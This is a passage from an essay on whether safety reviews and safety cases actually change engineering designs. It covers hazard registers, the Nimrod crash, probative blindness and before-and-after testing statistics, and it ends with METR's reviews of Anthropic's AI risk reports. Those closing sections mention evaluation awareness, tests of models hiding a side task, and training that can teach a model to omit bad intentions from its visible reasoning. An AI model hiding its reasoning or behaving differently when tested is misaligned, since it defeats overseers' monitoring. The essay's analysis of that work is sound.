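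Congress was considering stronger powers that autumn. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles the British ALARP duty but lacks its test of gross disproportion. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, which could include SB 53. In the House, a bipartisan group published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

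## Why a safety review can leave the design unchanged

AI developers have to produce more safety documents than before, but few rules require proof that anyone acted on the findings. Engineers in other industries have completed long safety reviews that left the design unchanged, and some of these reviews also made people more confident in a system that was about to fail.

### Four design changes in 31 documents

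The best direct count comes from Russell McMullan, an aeronautical engineer who served in the New Zealand air force and later joined a large railway project. He studied "safety in design", which means looking for hazards before a project is built, while changes are still cheap. According to the guidelines he read, its main purpose is to change the design. It is also meant to warn later users about remaining risks and to record the work.

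For a master's thesis at Griffith University in Australia, McMullan asked companies for whatever this work had produced on recent transport projects, including updated designs, notes on drawings and photos of whiteboards. Harper-Slade posted the request on a New Zealand safety forum. About 20 organisations sent 31 documents. Most were hazard registers, which are tables that list each hazard and the controls meant to deal with it. Nobody sent an altered drawing. McMullan sorted the contents into categories and themes until further reading turned up nothing new.

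In *Do safety in design processes change the design?*, an interview on The Safety of Work podcast, he said the documents listed about 4,000 controls for about 3,000 hazards and recorded four claimed changes to a design.

The rate of one change per 1,000 controls may make the process look worse than it was, because registers tend to repeat the same general precaution for many hazards. Counting documents is fairer, but the result is still poor. Even if each change came from a different document, 27 of the 31 contained no claim of a change.

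Safety engineers rank controls in a hierarchy, with removing the hazard by design at the top and training and protective equipment near the bottom. In one register, the proposed control for a gate that could swing open was to remind people to close it, although a spring would have closed it every time. Other entries, such as awarding the job to a competent contractor, weren't controls in any useful sense.

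Many entries were what McMullan calls "messages to the future", meaning instructions for a later designer, a contractor or a maintenance crew. Some were precise enough to be useful, but others only said that the law should be followed, without saying who was responsible. Designers sometimes wrote a future task in the column for existing controls, where no one would have a reason to look for it.

By the time of the safety workshop, designers have usually settled the trade-offs between standards, budget and schedule, and McMullan had the impression that they were defending those decisions. He advises teams to write general assumptions down once, instead of beside every hazard, and then to ask, for each hazard, how the design could change.

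The study could overstate or understate how often reviews change designs. Almost all the contributors knew McMullan personally, and some other people declined because they worried about confidentiality or liability. Firms willing to share their registers may have been prouder of them than most. But a designer who moves a staircase after a conversation may record the change only on the drawing, so the register would miss it. The study also covers only infrastructure in one country, and McMullan says the results don't match his experience in aviation. They also don't match the review of the UK EPR reactor, where regulators who could withhold approval obtained a new back-up system.

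Timing probably partly explains why some safety reviews change the design and others don't. The British Ministry of Defence's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists early design changes among the main benefits of a safety case. It also cites Kelly's observation that engineers often write the case after the design is final, which is too late for that benefit.

### The Nimrod safety case

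The Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, had been in service for more than 30 years before anyone began its safety case. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The danger had built up as the manufacturer fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, its successor added another hot-air system in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

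BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the MOD wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

The Nimrod Review found that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct, hazard H73, was in both groups. The review concluded that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The MOD team approved the work without reading the reports carefully and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance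 in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had not contributed to the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

The fatal hazard had a number and an entry in the file, but the follow-up failed. Haddon-Cave attributes much of that failure to a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but much of it came from younger aircraft doing different work, and the heavy use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq was recent. There had also been warnings, including a history of fuel leaks and a ruptured hot duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

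Haddon-Cave found what he calls "paper safety" throughout military safety cases. Consultants padded the cases to justify their invoices, and auditors checked them for correct procedure rather than substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff are so busy arguing that a system is safe that they don't make it safe.

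One of the traps Haddon-Cave takes from Kelly is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the writers know that something doesn't work as intended but explain why it is acceptable rather than redesign it, because a redesign would cost too much or embarrass someone. This can be hard to distinguish from a proper ALARP argument, which may also conclude that a change isn't worth its cost, but only after someone has seriously considered making it.

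Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable, and the review concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with major input from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would stop assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe. The MOD's manual quotes him repeatedly but keeps the term "safety case".

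### When a check could not have found the problem

Andrew Rae, who supervised McMullan's thesis, has studied how safety work can produce confidence without knowledge. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) distinguishes between improving safety directly, for example by adding a second way to stop a machine, assessing safety, which tells people more about the risk, and demonstrating safety to someone else, such as a regulator. The same activity may do more than one of these, and trying to demonstrate safety sometimes exposes a fault.

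A review that changes nothing in the design can therefore still be useful if people understand the risk better afterwards. Rae and Alexander are concerned with activities that give people more confidence than the knowledge gained can justify, which they call probative blindness. They set three conditions for it:

- Someone carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
- People intend or believe that the activity will provide new information about safety.
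- The beliefs of the organisation's decision makers do not change as a result.

Taken alone, the last condition would also apply to a sound test that correctly confirms a safe design, so it matters whether the activity would have revealed a danger if there had been one. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a battery is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. An inspection passes 99% of sound batteries, but it also passes 95% of faulty ones. A pass should multiply the odds by 99/95, which raises the manager's confidence to only 90.4%. If the manager comes away 99% sure, almost all of the added confidence is unjustified. Tests of an AI model can have the same defect if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

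The supplier of the Boeing 787's batteries scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft failed within nine days of each other. Investigators found that the scanner's resolution had been too low to show those defects, and that batteries in service had many of them. The supplier had also driven a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that the fault would not spread to other cells, but in both incidents it did. Boeing and the FAA had each reviewed the safety analysis without noticing the mistake.

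In 2010, a test on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig showed that the cement was not sealing the well, but the crew explained the result away. They had lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, and it rose again. Instead of concluding that the seal had failed, they attributed the rise to fluid squeezing the pipe from outside. They repeated the test on a smaller pipe and accepted the low reading there, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died.

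Foam had been falling from the space shuttle's fuel tank since the first flight, and NASA kept closing the issue in its reviews. One report estimated a 1% chance of losing foam from a particular area, but it left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. Accident investigators later estimated the chance at 10%. In 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The engineers who analysed the damage had been unsure of their conclusion, but less of that uncertainty came through as the analysis was passed up to the mission's managers.

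The fourth case is an Australian government scheme that paid for home insulation. Four people died on its projects in 2009 and 2010, two of them electrocuted when installers fixed foil insulation with metal staples. Industry representatives had warned officials beforehand about deaths in New Zealand involving the same material. The officials then held risk workshops, but the final risk register omitted training and workplace safety.

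To find these examples, Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities in official accident reports and eliminated those with another explanation. For instance, they excluded activities that made people aware of a danger nobody then dealt with, which is a different failure that also leaves the design unchanged. Their method shows that probative blindness happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because they began with accidents and accepted the official reports' accounts of the causes.

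### Whether arguing for safety biases the search

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case itself is part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines it narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that setting out to prove safety invites confirmation bias, which a regulator who reads the argument may come to share. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

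Leveson prefers processes that the regulator prescribes. In a 2014 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she argued that people following a required process don't get to choose what to show the regulator, so the bias doesn't arise. Ladkin asked why the bias, if it is so serious, doesn't cripple the designated reviewers who check civil aircraft designs.

Aviation accidents suggest that Leveson overstates her contrast. The 787's batteries and the 737 MAX both went through American certification, which prescribes much of the process, and Boeing still missed the hazards in its assessments. None of the four accidents Rae and Alexander discuss happened under a regime built around safety cases. A prescribed process can require a manufacturer to run a simulation, but someone still has to choose which failures to simulate.

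Leveson also observes that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because a high accident rate may be the reason an industry has them.

The objection about bias is stronger, but there are ways to address it without abandoning safety cases. In the same discussion, Squair said he would trust safety cases more if reviewers with no stake in the system routinely attacked them, and more still if the writers had to argue that the system was unsafe. Assurance 2.0 similarly requires writers to search for defeaters.

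Ryan Greenblatt makes a version of Leveson's objection for AI companies in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Greenblatt expects that a company unable to write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, so its researchers would face pressure to make a weak argument look strong. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the best evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and staff views. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review these reports.

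The main objection, which Greenblatt considers at length, is that this demands too little of developers, who control most of the evidence and may avoid looking for anything that would embarrass them. Thin evidence is a reason to stop if developers have to prove safety, but a reason to continue if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but doubts that a failed safety case would stop one. As a compromise, a developer could include its safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

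A reader commenting on the article doubts that a new name will make anyone more willing to write about extreme dangers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives this doubt some support. It has the name Greenblatt prefers, but most of it argues that the risk is very low.

Buhl and colleagues think that setting out a safety argument explicitly lets developers and outsiders spot weaknesses in a risk assessment. Leveson's view can also be true, because an explicit argument can be easier for a critic to attack even if writing it made the author less critical. The benefit then depends on critics who can see the evidence and whose objections the developer has to answer.

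The disagreement was still unresolved in early 2026. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Greenblatt's view that safety cases with a less demanding threshold would influence companies only slightly, especially the less responsible ones. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests a demanding threshold of less than a 0.25% total chance of existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime.

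### Whether safety cases work at all

Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have spent much of their careers developing safety cases, say the evidence for the method's value is poor. The main study they found, a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues, identified seven claims by supporters, including that safety cases organise information better than conventional methods. The review relied on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work and on publications with little systematic testing. Accounts of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes.

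Some of the obstacles are practical. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop a system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Accidents are also too rare to be a convenient measure. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of serious accidents at a certain type of plant, from one in 1,000 years of operation to one in 2,000. If a regulator required them at 100 plants but not at another 100, the expected number of accidents after ten years would be one half in the first group and one in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

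Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to study how a safety case affects what engineers do, and to test rival explanations against each other. Some of these explanations should be unfavourable to safety cases, since a safety case at least uses money that could have paid for other safety work. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) offers one such explanation, that people can produce a safety document without solving the problem and then end up managing the document instead of the problem.

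A more favourable explanation is that writing the safety argument helps engineers understand their system better. This fits the UK EPR, where extra analysis uncovered improvements. If the explanation is right, researchers who see the manual work as a weakness and try to automate it could remove the most useful part of the process.

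## How to show that a review changed the design

McMullan could count only the design changes that someone had claimed in writing. To check a claim, an outsider needs evidence that the system now behaves differently from the one the reviewers examined, and that it would not have changed without the review. Good records can show whether the behaviour changed, but deciding whether the review caused the change always involves some judgement.

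### Six records

Suppose reviewers report that a car's pedestrian detector often misses wheelchair users at dusk. The developers add training images of such cases, retrain the model and announce that the review made the car safer. An outsider could check that claim with six records.

| Record | In this example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Dated baseline | On 2 March the team stores the parameters, data list, training settings and surrounding software | A fix that was already in place, or a "before" version that nobody can recover |
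| Finding | On 9 March reviewers log that this version misses 36 of 400 wheelchair users at dusk | A reason that somebody invented after the change |
| Decision with a named owner | On 16 March the engineer responsible for the detector orders new training images and cites the finding | A finding that everybody read and nobody acted on |
| Difference between baselines | The version stored on 20 April has 3,000 more images in its data list | A change to the documents alone, or other changes that nobody mentioned |
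| Retest | The new version misses 12 of 400 wheelchair users in fresh images | A change that left the problem as it was |
| Updated safety case | The argument about pedestrians refers to the new version and its results | An old argument attached to a new system |

The dates should come from a system that the design team cannot edit. The named owner matters because a recorded finding can go unaddressed for years, as the Nimrod's fatal hazard did. Comparing the model's parameters before and after a change shows only that most of them are different, so the comparison also has to cover the data, settings and software, and the retest has to show how the model's behaviour changed.

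No single standard defines how to show that a review changed the design of a trained system. The baselines, recorded decisions and change histories used to show it come from configuration management, which nuclear and aviation rules require. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, extends this practice to the safety case by treating its requirements, argument, evidence and context as a configuration. Regulators of medical software recommend tying each planned change to a test with a pass mark set in advance.

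These records can support only an inference that a review caused a change. A team could follow every rule of configuration management and produce a flawless record of a change it had planned a year before the review.

### The before-and-after calculation

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds. In the example it rises from 0.91 on the first 400 images to 0.97 on 400 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one pair of samples to another, is

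√(0.91 × 0.09/400 + 0.97 × 0.03/400) ≈ 0.0167

The 0.06 gain in recall is about 3.6 standard errors. If the true recall had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 2,000 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.027 to 0.093.

This assumes the images are independent. If each set of 400 contains ten nearly identical frames from each of 40 video clips, the standard error is about three times larger and the gain is only 1.1 standard errors.

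The second test uses images the developers haven't seen, as AMLAS requires. These images might be easier, so the team should also run the old version on them.

Retraining can also move the result by itself, since it starts from new random numbers and may use updated software. The team therefore needs a control, which is a model retrained at the same time and in the same way but without the wheelchair images. To keep the amount of training equal, the control could get 3,000 extra images of ordinary daytime streets. The results might look like this:

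| Model | Test images | Recall | Likely reason for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | First 400 | 0.91 | |
| Old version | Fresh 400 | 0.92 | Easier images |
| Retrained control | Fresh 400 | 0.94 | Retraining |
| Retrained with wheelchair images | Fresh 400 | 0.97 | The new training images |

Only three of the six points would then come from the new training images. If the last two rows are treated as separate samples, they differ by about 2.1 standard errors. Since both models were tested on the same images, the team can compare them more precisely by looking only at the images on which their results differ. If the control alone missed 16 people and the new model alone missed 4, the difference is (16 − 4)/√20, or 2.7 standard errors.

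Even that comparison covers only one training run of each kind. Suppose recall has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs that differ only in their random seeds. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a three-point gap could easily be luck. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the average gap from this source falls to about 0.95 points, and a three-point average gap would be much more convincing.

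A developer who only wants to know whether to release the new model can skip the control and test the old and new versions on the same images. The control is for checking whether the reviewers' diagnosis was right. If the team would not have retrained without the review, the two points from retraining are also a result of the review, though not of its advice about wheelchairs.

### A real before-and-after test

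Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares its first version with a second, which adds another neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The change was a planned improvement, not a response to a safety review, but the comparison raises the same statistical problems.

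Both versions assessed the same 300 patients. The second version found 37 of the 83 people with the disease and correctly cleared 191 of the 217 without it. The first found 34 and correctly cleared 188. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and judging by the published figures, the second was right about eight of them. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The second version may well be better, but this test doesn't establish that.

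The test aimed only to show that the second version was not worse than the first by more than ten percentage points, and the second version passed comfortably. Ten points is a generous allowance when the first version finds only 41% of cases. The results also don't include a model with the new network but without the patient data, so we can't tell which addition helped.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also found that both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good. A safety reviewer worried about missed early disease would have to conclude that the update did not fix this problem.

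### What code reviews alter

Software projects are a good place to study the effects of review because they store every version of the code along with the reviewers' comments. In *Modern code reviews in open-source projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes to code under review in two projects. About three-quarters made the code easier to maintain, and the rest corrected what it did. Developers discarded 7% to 35% of the reviewers' suggestions, and made 10% to 22% of the changes without an explicit suggestion.

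*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli's study at Microsoft, found that people did reviews mainly to catch defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected and had other benefits, such as spreading knowledge through the team.

Most of the changes that Beller and colleagues counted would therefore not be design changes as defined here, because tidying code does not normally change what it does. A safety review could likewise produce a long, accurate list of improvements without making any accident less likely.

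In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 AI code-review tools and more than 22,000 of their comments. Of 178 established projects that had set up a tool, 66 showed no comments from it. A safety process can likewise be documented but never carried out. Where the tools did comment, their effect on the code varied widely. Developers were more likely to act on comments that were short, included sample code and came from a review they had requested.

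That suggests a safety reviewer should propose a specific change, such as a spring for the gate in McMullan's register, instead of giving a general warning. The evidence is indirect, because a suggestion may also be easy to accept when little is at stake. Sun and colleagues used a language model to judge whether later code addressed each comment, which does not prove that the comment caused the change.

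### Giving the review credit

The developers might have fixed the detector without the review. The best evidence of what they would have done is their plan from the day before the finding. If they had scheduled the wheelchair images for June and the review moved the work to April, the review deserves credit for two months of earlier protection. It deserves no credit if they had already ordered the images for April.

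Comparisons between companies are misleading because careful teams tend to commission thorough reviews. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, call it an open question whether safe designs come from following a standard or from practitioners who "cared enough to deliver it". They found surprisingly few empirical studies that could help answer it.

A company with many similar systems could run an experiment. For example, it could choose 20 of its 40 detectors at random for review in spring and review the rest in autumn. If, by the end of summer, the teams have fixed serious weaknesses in 12 detectors in the first group and 5 in the second, the reviews probably account for about seven of those 12. Few companies have 40 comparable systems, and none should delay reviewing a system it suspects is dangerous.

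Some designers fix problems before the review starts, as the offshore operator did when it moved its living quarters in expectation of new rules. The reviewers then find nothing, and the review looks useless even though it prompted the work. To detect this, the company should store the baseline when it announces the review and ask designers to record their reasons for any change after that. Those reasons may be self-serving, but a burst of safety fixes just after the announcement on project after project would be hard to explain unless the reviews had prompted them.

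Designers should also reject some findings. Suppose 12 of the 36 "missed wheelchair users" turn out to be mislabelled empty wheelchairs. The detector then missed 24 of 388 people, and its real recall was 0.94. If the target was 0.93, the team could reasonably leave the model alone and correct the labels. The record should include the reason, the evidence and the name of the person who decided. Somebody outside the design team should check a sample of these rejections.

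### Risks that move and counts that mislead

A fix for one group of people can endanger another. Suppose the team also makes the detector more sensitive, which raises recall for wheelchair users at dusk by six percentage points. In a million images, 500 of which show a wheelchair user at dusk, that means 30 more detections. If the false alarm rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12% of images, the detector also reports about 200 more pedestrians who aren't there. Whether the change makes the car safer overall depends on how often each kind of error leads to a crash, so the retest has to cover unnecessary braking as well as missed pedestrians.

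Small losses are easy to miss. If recall for cyclists falls from 0.95 to 0.93, testing each version on 400 images of cyclists will usually not detect the drop, because it is only 1.2 standard errors. A report of "no significant change" would then be true but unhelpful. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept and collect enough images to rule out a larger one. If true recall were still 0.95, the team would need about 1,500 images for each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of two percentage points.

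If managers set a target for the number of design changes because reviews rarely produce any, reviewers could meet it with trivial findings. Designers could also split one fix into five or leave some easy faults for the reviewers to find. Counting comments is no better, because some contain no evaluation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written code, separates such comments from the rest before measuring how involved the reviewers were.

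An auditor could instead pick ten findings at random, including rejected ones, and follow each through the six records. The auditor could then pick ten design changes and trace each back to its origin. This takes longer than counting, but it is harder to manipulate because nobody knows which items the auditor will choose. It also finds important changes that did not come from the review.

### Tracing a change through the argument

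After a change, engineers have to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. Kelly and McDermid divide this work into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the first, engineers recognise that something challenges the safety case, mark the affected element on its GSN diagram, and follow the arrows to see what else may fail. In the second, they choose a repair and work back down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

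Their example is the computer system that shuts down a reactor, which must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The flaw casts doubt on the 2.7-second figure and potentially on the 5-second claim it supports, but the test result still supports the 5-second claim with time to spare. The engineers decide to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they replace the 2.7-second claim and leave the 5-second claim as it was.

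A safety margin and two different kinds of evidence limited the damage here, and Kelly and McDermid recommend both features. They also warn that a repair can cause its own damage, so engineers have to trace its effects in the same way.

A challenge to evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. A challenge to context, such as "daylight only", also spreads downwards, because every claim beneath it inherits that condition. The method is designed to mark everything that might be affected, and an engineer then decides what is. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason whenever the engineer decides there is "no impact", since a wrong decision can hide the consequences of a change.

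Retraining casts doubt on much more of the evidence than a flawed timing tool does. It calls into question every test result for the old parameters, including results for cyclists and children that had nothing to do with the finding. The hazard analysis, the car's stopping distance and the evidence for conventional safeguards may still hold. Developers of trained systems therefore have a practical reason to base as much of the safety argument as they can on parts they don't retrain.

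The method can restore an argument without improving the system. When a claim fails, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the engineers could weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions of use or find more evidence, although they also mention design changes such as adding a back-up. A team that lowers its recall target from 0.95 to 0.90 can make its safety case consistent without changing the car. An updated safety case is therefore weak evidence of a design change unless the other five records support it.

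GSN diagrams also leave out some dependencies between pieces of evidence. Two test reports may look independent on the diagram but use the same faulty labels, and engineers have to notice this before they start tracing.

### Updating the safety case from live data

A safety case written before a system enters service relies on predictions that experience may contradict. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The argument would then no longer hold, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

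Suppose the safety case for the pedestrian detector claims a recall of at least 0.95 at dusk. In the first months of use, the company identifies 200 wheelchair users whom its cars passed at dusk, and finds that the detector missed 20. With a recall of 0.95, it would miss about 10 on average, and would miss 20 or more less than 1% of the time. Software could compare the live figures with the claim every night and mark the claim as doubtful if they fall short.

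But the detector can't report the people it missed. The company needs another source, such as radar or staff who watch a random sample of recordings. If that source misses the same people, the live figure will be too favourable. Someone also has to decide what to do about a doubtful claim. Kelly and McDermid built a tool that follows a challenge through the diagram, but concluded that software can't assess the impact without an engineer.

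### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical AI must normally apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, a manufacturer can describe some future changes in its original application and, if the FDA approves the plan, make them later without a new application.

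FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. FDA suggests a table that matches every change to its methods, which would give a later investigator several of the six records in one place.

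The manufacturer sets the pass mark before it has any results. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something outside the plan. A company eager to release an update could interpret this exception too broadly.

FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. If each update may be up to two points worse than the last, five updates could lose ten points, and only the comparison with the original would reveal it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the plan should also include checks that performance hasn't dropped in areas the change wasn't meant to affect, and criteria for returning to the earlier version.

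An approved plan is binding, although the guidance is not. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally. The approval letter names the version of the plan, and the manufacturer will generally need a new approval to change the plan.

The plans cover only changes that somebody foresaw, within the device's existing purpose, which could include retraining on more data from an under-represented group of patients. A review is most valuable when it finds a problem nobody expected, and fixing that problem will often require a new application. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes the same criticism of a European proposal to introduce such plans, because makers of innovative devices often can't predict what they will need to change.

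Of 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The EU's AI Act also doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a set of shared principles that countries can choose to adopt.

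The approach will be harder to apply to devices built on general-purpose models, on which FDA (2026) asked for public comment the same month. A manufacturer can promise to test each new version of its own model against the original. If it uses another company's model, as the hospital's triage tool does, it can keep that promise only if that company keeps the original available.

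## What reviews of AI models have changed

Outsiders can rarely get all six records for a general-purpose AI model, because the developer holds the baselines and most of the test results. They have to rely on published reviews and whatever the developer discloses about its response. Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which has let outside reviewers criticise its safety arguments in public, so its lapses are easier to find than those of companies that publish less.

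### Changes to the document

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the most visible result has been better-written reports. It reviewed the 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 before publication, and both organizations revised their drafts during the review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared.

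The models stayed the same throughout. Anthropic (2025) says its edits during the review clarified the existing situation and did not focus on new safeguards.

In 2026 METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6. For each, it wrote one review of the report it first received and another of the revised version.

| Argument under review | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after revision |
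|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4, 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Section on automated research, 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

A drop in the number of objections may not mean that the model has changed. The first version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, objected that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of dangerous goals, when other stages of training could also produce them. After Anthropic revised its report, METR moved its verdict on that claim from "mostly agree" to "agree", although the model was the same.

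Anthropic settled some objections privately. METR had asked for more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models, and dropped the point after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers of the public report can't judge that explanation. Anthropic also told METR that its own SHADE-Arena tests, in which a model tries to hide a side task, had methodological problems and probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

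METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the original report. That seems right, since the later review partly measures how well a company answers its reviewers.

The review of the section on automated research was harsher. Anthropic had argued, based mainly on the survey of 16 staff, that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 45%. Five of them had at first given higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with those five. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

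METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. By the definition used for safety cases, Anthropic had a true claim without an adequate argument for it. The finding came in May, long after Opus 4.6 was released, so it could improve the next survey but not affect the release decision.

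Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review, which METR wants to remove from future agreements. METR could tell the public that a review was under way, which limited the risk of a veto because people would have noticed if the review never appeared.

### Changes to training

In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, one of which was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. Such penalties can teach a model to leave those intentions out of its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

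Anthropic acknowledges "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions, and says that working with METR "helped accelerate some changes in our practices". It had moved away from this kind of training in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also credits the internal and external reviews with supporting training changes that make a model's reasoning easier to monitor.

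This is good evidence that a review affected a design, because the developer admits a mistake that it had no reason to invent. But "accelerate" suggests that some of the changes were already coming. Sonnet 4.5 went on sale less than six weeks after METR's official review began, so METR's questions are unlikely to have shaped most of the model's training. As with the wheelchair images that a team had already scheduled for June, the review can be credited with the time it saved, but Anthropic has not published how much time that was.

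The discovery also depended on METR being able to ask follow-up questions. The outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report used only the report, so it could not have found a mistake like this one. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of that report and had not done so.

The change in practice did not hold completely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that configuration errors caused some later training runs to train on the model's reasoning. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its production training environments (the practice tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning) for about a month. It rebuilt the software and added technical barriers against this mistake. The 2025 review had changed Anthropic's policy, but technical barriers prevent the mistake more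 reliably than a policy does.

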